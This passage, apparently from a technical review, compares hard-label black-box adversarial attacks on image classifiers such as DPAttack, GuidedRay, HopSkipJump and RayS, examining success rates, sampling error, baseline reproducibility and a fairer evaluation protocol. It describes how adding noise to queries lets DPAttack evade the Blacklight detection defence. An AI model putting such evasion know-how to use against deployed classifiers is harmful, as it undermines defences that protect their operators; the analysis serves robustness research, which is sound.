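| ViT | 100 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 18.5 |
| | 500 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 20.0 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| | 1,000 | 11.5 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 22.0 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 38.5 |
| | 5,000 | 29.5 | 57.5 | 47.0 | 55.5 | 52.5 | 59.5 | 62.0 |

DPAttack's lead is widest at 1,000 queries and much smaller at 5,000. On ResNet-50, Tangent Attack gained 36.5 percentage points between those two budgets, while the better DPAttack variant gained 23.

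This test leaves out RayS and ADBA, so DPAttack's lead could come from its own starting pattern and search, or from searching over signs in general. It also leaves out Triangle Attack, which was among the best L2 attacks at 1,000 queries in earlier comparisons, and includes no adversarially trained network.

### Results in L-infinity

With an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the gap is far larger. These are success rates in percent on ResNet-50:

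| Attack | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 15.0 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| BounceAttack (better start) | 16.0 | 25.5 | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| TtBA | 7.5 | 19.0 | 32.5 | 67.5 |
| RayS | 25.0 | 70.5 | 89.5 | 100.0 |
| ADBA | 49.5 | 87.5 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| DPAttack, block per image | 66.0 | 92.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |

With more queries, an L2-style search can come close to a sign-based attack even in this norm. On a CLIP model, an image classifier trained on pictures and their captions, TtBA's success rate rose from 32.5% with 1,000 queries to 89.5% with 30,000, while DPAttack's rose from 78.5% to 99.5%.

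The choice of attack changes how robust a defended network appears. On an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, with the same limit and 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 10.5% of images, RayS on 44.5% and the better DPAttack variant on 50.5%. An evaluator who ran only HopSkipJump would have concluded that about 90% of images resist attack, even though at least half can be attacked successfully.

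Liu and colleagues also tested Blacklight, a defence that stores fingerprints of recent queries and raises an alarm when too many match. With at most 100 queries on ViT, Blacklight detected every run of HopSkipJump, TtBA, RayS and ADBA, and none succeeded. When the researchers added random noise to DPAttack's queries, Blacklight detected none of its runs, and the attack succeeded on 43% of images. Without the noise, Blacklight detected 76.5% of DPAttack's runs and 24.5% succeeded. Much of DPAttack's advantage therefore comes from the noise, which the other attacks didn't get and might also benefit from.

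### Targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, the main comparison uses L-infinity distance. Yuan and colleagues tested GuidedRay on 1,000 images per dataset, with a limit of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.2 for ImageNet. The ImageNet limit allows each pixel value to change by up to 51 out of 255 brightness levels. GuidedRay and the L2-style baselines all received the same single image of the target class, while RayS started without one. The table gives success rates in percent.

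| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 | CIFAR-100, 1,000 | CIFAR-100, 5,000 | ImageNet, 1,000 | ImageNet, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.9 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| HopSkipJump | 8.7 | 51.8 | 1.4 | 16.6 | 18.3 | 35.5 |
| Tangent Attack | 9.1 | 51.0 | 1.5 | 15.5 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| BounceAttack | 10.8 | 69.5 | 1.8 | 26.1 | 15.6 | 29.0 |
| RayS | 14.1 | 38.9 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
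| GuidedRay | 31.3 | 81.0 | 5.3 | 30.4 | 24.6 | 40.2 |

GuidedRay leads everywhere, but by 5,000 queries its lead over the best baseline was shrinking on all three datasets. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's success rate rose 10 points between 3,000 and 5,000 queries, while GuidedRay's rose 4.6. If the trends on each dataset continued, the best baseline would catch up between 6,000 and 7,000 queries. This is only a rough estimate, because success curves usually flatten. Yuan and colleagues recorded runs up to 10,000 queries but report success rates only up to 5,000, so their data could show whether the baselines catch up.

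GuidedRay's success rate also has a limit that the L2 attacks don't have, because GuidedRay must first find a sign direction that reaches the target class. With one target picture and 10,000 queries, it found such a direction for only 42.0% of ImageNet images and 41.2% of CIFAR-100 images.

Giving GuidedRay 30 target pictures raised its success rate on ImageNet at 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%. The baselines weren't given extra pictures in this test, although CGBA-H also benefits from choosing among several. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images with one picture and 5,000 queries, while the best baselines succeeded on 1.3%.

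### Sampling error

With 200 images, chance alone can produce a gap of several points. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are two success rates measured on separate samples of $n$ images, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} .$$

The standard error of the gap between 67.5% and 61.5% is 4.8 points, so the 6-point gap on ResNet-50 at 5,000 queries is 1.3 standard errors. Researchers usually want at least two before they rule out chance. The next table gives the gap in percentage points between the better DPAttack variant and the best L2 attack, with the number of standard errors in brackets.

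| Network | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9.0 (2.7) | 16.5 (3.8) | 18.5 (3.9) | 6.0 (1.3) |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 (2.2) | 14.5 (3.4) | 21.5 (4.7) | 1.5 (0.3) |
| ViT | 11.0 (3.3) | 10.5 (2.4) | 11.5 (2.5) | 4.5 (0.9) |

Chance is unlikely to explain the lead at 500 and 1,000 queries, but it could plausibly explain the lead at 5,000. At 5,000 queries, the lead averages 4.0 points across the three networks, or about 1.4 standard errors. For the variant that picks a block size per image, the average lead is 2.3 points, or 0.8 standard errors. This variant gives a fairer comparison, because the fixed block size was chosen for its success rate.

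If both attacks ran on the same 200 images, the comparison is more precise than these numbers imply. At 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, DPAttack succeeded on 135 images and Tangent Attack on 123. The standard error of this gap depends on how many images only one of the attacks succeeded on. The gap would be two standard errors if there were 36 such images (24 for DPAttack and 12 for Tangent Attack), but 1.3 if there were about 92, as expected when the two attacks' outcomes are unrelated. The success rates alone are not enough to tell which count is closer to the actual one.

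The runs at different budgets also appear to have been separate. HopSkipJump's L2 success rate on DenseNet-121 fell from 8.0% with 500 queries to 5.5% with 1,000, which can't happen if the same run continues. New random choices or a different setting could explain this drop. RayS makes no random choices, but its success rate on the CLIP model also fell, from 96.5% with 30,000 queries to 95.5% with 40,000, and its average number of queries fell from 3,024 to 1,211, so either the images or the settings must have changed.

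The L2 results also contain at least one clerical error. On DenseNet-121 with a budget of 500, Tangent Attack's successful runs have a median of 150 queries and an average of 490. With that median and budget, the average can't be above about 325. The same average appears in the results for 1,000 queries, so someone probably copied it into the wrong row.

### Do the baselines match their published distances?

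If an attack's median distance is below 5, it has found a perturbation shorter than 5 for at least half of the images, so published medians can be used to check success rates. The table compares the medians that Reza's group measured on ResNet-50 at 5,000 queries with the success rates from Liu's group at the same budget.

| Attack | Published median L2 distance | Implied success rate at a limit of 5 | Measured in the DPAttack study |
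|---|---|---|---|
| CGBA | 1.44 | at least 50% | 34.0% |
| SurFree | 2.65 | at least 50% | 52.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 3.76 | at least 50% | 10.0% |
| Tangent Attack | 3.77 | at least 50% | 61.5% |

SurFree and Tangent Attack pass the check, while CGBA and HopSkipJump fail it. Sampling error can't explain the failures, because their success rates are 4.5 and 11 standard errors below 50%. The published HopSkipJump distance is also well supported, since three groups found medians below 5 at this budget, including 2.30 in the original experiments and 4.01 in the GeoDA comparison.

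The query counts rule out one possible cause, that the L2 test ran the L-infinity version of HopSkipJump. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's bisection takes 26 halvings in the L2 version and 35 in the L-infinity version, so the L2 version should finish its first update nine queries earlier. On DenseNet-121, with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 queries, the median number of queries among successful runs was 59, 99 and 149 in the L-infinity test and 50, 90 and 140 in the L2 test, nine fewer each time.

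These counts also show that HopSkipJump stalled. On ResNet-50 with a budget of 5,000 queries, half of its successes came within 141 queries, at about the time of its first update. In the original HopSkipJump experiments, by contrast, the median distance fell from 9.75 at 1,000 queries to 2.30 at 5,000.

A harder-to-fool network or set of images doesn't explain the conflict either. HopSkipJump and Tangent Attack differ only in the jump they make after each estimate, and earlier untargeted comparisons found almost equal distances for them. Here one succeeded on 10.0% of images and the other on 61.5%. RayS and ADBA also needed fewer queries here than in the ADBA paper. On ResNet-50 at a limit of 0.05, their medians were 263 and 102, compared with 721 and 332.

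The problem may be related to convolutional networks. HopSkipJump, BounceAttack and CGBA all did much better on ViT than on ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 at 5,000 queries. By contrast, Reza and colleagues found that HopSkipJump and CGBA produced shorter perturbations on ResNet-50 than on ViT. In Khine and colleagues' targeted tests, CGBA-H was also unusually weak on ResNet-50 but close to its published distance on ViT.

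Numerical rounding is one possible cause, because HopSkipJump's recommended sampling step on ImageNet is so small that low-precision arithmetic would round it away. But Tangent Attack builds on HopSkipJump and should have the same problem, unless its code uses larger steps. Liu's group has released its code and data, so others can look for the cause.

Published distances suggest a much smaller gap at 1,000 queries. CGBA's median distance on ResNet-50 was 6.03, so somewhat fewer than half of the images were within 5, while DPAttack's success rate was 44.5%. Triangle Attack's median was similar, at 6.26, and on ResNet-18 it succeeded on 51.5% of images at a tighter limit of 3.9. These experiments used different images, and partly different networks, so they don't show that DPAttack would do worse than the L2 attacks. But they do make its 18.5-point lead over the best rerun baseline a doubtful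 estimate of its lead over the best L2 attack.

### Which version did the GuidedRay comparison use?

Yuan and colleagues don't say whether they ran their baselines in L2 or L-infinity form, and HopSkipJump's scores point both ways.

The targeted scores are compatible with the L-infinity version of HopSkipJump. In HopSkipJump's original experiments, that version had a median L-infinity norm of 0.219 on ImageNet and 0.028 on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries, so a little under half of the images should be within 0.2 on ImageNet and a little over half within 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The GuidedRay study measured 35.5% and 51.8%.

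HopSkipJump's success rate of 19.2% in the untargeted ImageNet experiment is lower than its original results would predict. The original median L-infinity distance at 5,000 queries was 0.017, so more than half of the images should be within 0.03. The L2 version would come closer to 19.2%, since its published median L2 distances of 2.3 to 4.0 correspond to L-infinity norms of about 0.03 to 0.05 if the entries of the perturbation are Gaussian. The group may have used different versions in the two experiments, or its DenseNet-121 may have been harder to attack than the original ResNet-50.

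### Starting points and first updates

DPAttack starts closer to the original image than most other attacks because its frequency noise reaches the decision boundary sooner than Gaussian noise does. An L2 attack that starts farther away has little chance to catch up within 100 queries.

Some L2 attacks also show no progress until they complete their first estimate of the normal. HopSkipJump's first batch is 100 queries by default, so with that setting it can't succeed on a smaller budget. Liu's group therefore tuned the batch sizes of HopSkipJump, BounceAttack and Tangent Attack. The query counts above suggest that HopSkipJump used batches of about 10, 50 and 100 for budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000.

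The list of tuned attacks doesn't include CGBA or TtBA. With a budget of 100, CGBA's successful runs took a median of 73 or 74 queries on all three networks. That is about enough to find the boundary, make its first 30-query estimate and search one arc, so CGBA had probably completed only one update. In the L-infinity test on ResNet-50, TtBA's first successes came after about 75 queries, so its lack of successes at 50 reflects its schedule rather than the quality of its search.

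An attacker on a tight budget faces these delays, so it is fair to count them when comparing complete attacks. But a comparison of the search methods alone would start every attack from the same mislabelled image, as Maho and colleagues did for SurFree. To measure how much of the early lead comes from DPAttack's frequency noise, one could start Tangent Attack from that noise and DPAttack's search from plain noise.

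### A limit of 5 hides the cost of signs

The L2 test's limit of 5 is too loose to measure the disadvantage of using only sign perturbations. On ResNet-50, CGBA reaches a median distance of 0.59 with 20,000 queries. If the boundary is flat and its normal is Gaussian, this implies that the best sign perturbation has a length of at most 0.74 for at least half of the images. When DPAttack fails on these images, it has run out of queries before finding a sign pattern that is short enough.

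The disadvantage of sign-based attacks should appear at L2 limits of about 1 and budgets of 20,000 queries or more, where the L2 attacks find perturbations close to the minimum size. It would be larger if the attacker had to submit 8-bit image files, because even the smallest sign perturbation on ImageNet would then exceed an L2 limit of 1.

The success rate at a single distance limit also doesn't show how close the failed attacks came. An attack that ends at a distance of 5.1 on every image scores zero, and so does one that ends at 50. GuidedRay partly addresses the problem of matching query budgets by reporting the area under the curve of success against queries, up to 5,000 queries. On ImageNet, the area was 0.308 for GuidedRay and 0.238 for HopSkipJump. This measure covers all budgets in that range, but only one distance limit.

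### Evidence from other groups

All the baseline results above come from papers that proposed a competing attack. Researchers have good reason to tune their own method and less reason to notice that a baseline is underperforming. Tests by a neutral group could help, but *Back in Black*, the 2021 survey by Mahmood and colleagues, compiles results from 20 papers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including those for HopSkipJump, GeoDA, QEBA, RayS and SurFree. These results reflect each paper's own choice of images, networks and starting points.

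Mahmood and colleagues' survey provides a framework for deciding when two success rates are comparable. They start from the attacker's abilities and constraints in each paper, and they observe that papers on new attacks often leave out other leading methods. Their chart of ImageNet attacks marks the norm and whether each attack was targeted, because a query count means little without that information.

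The two 2026 studies partly replicate each other in L-infinity, because both ran untargeted attacks on DenseNet-121. With 1,000 queries, Liu's group measured 86.5% for RayS and 17.5% for HopSkipJump at a limit of 0.05. At the stricter limit of 0.03, Yuan's group measured 67.6% and 12.6%. RayS scored far higher in both studies. However, both HopSkipJump results look low given the distances originally reported for it, and two groups that use the same public code could repeat the same error. The L2 test has no comparable second measurement.

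### A protocol for a fairer comparison

Most of these problems have practical remedies:

- Before comparing attacks, check that each baseline reproduces a published median on the same network. For HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 with 5,000 queries, the published medians range from 2.30 to 4.01.
- Run both families in both norms. The L2 test should include RayS and ADBA as well as HopSkipJump, CGBA, SurFree, Tangent Attack and Triangle Attack. Use the matching version of any attack that has one for each norm, and say so.
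- Use the same 1,000 images for every attack. A gap of 67.5% to 61.5% would then be 2.8 standard errors even without pairing the results image by image. Repeat the random attacks with several seeds.
- Run each attack once from its own start and once from a shared start. In targeted attacks, give every method the same number of target pictures. Report attacks that use a substitute network or an autoencoder separately.
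- Let each run continue to 20,000 queries, and record the smallest L2 and L-infinity norms found after every query. One run then provides the result for every smaller budget. An attack whose settings depend on the budget, such as GeoDA, needs a separate run for each one.
- Plot the success rate against the distance limit at 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries, and give the median distances too. Publish the results for each image, so that others can compare attacks pair by pair.
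- Include at least one adversarially trained network, and repeat part of the test with images rounded to 8 bits.
- Run strong white-box attacks on the same images, such as Carlini and Wagner's for L2 and projected gradient descent for L-infinity. For each image, divide the hard-label distance by the shortest distance that any attack found. A ratio of 3 means that the hard-label attack alone would have overstated the distance to the nearest adversarial example at least threefold.
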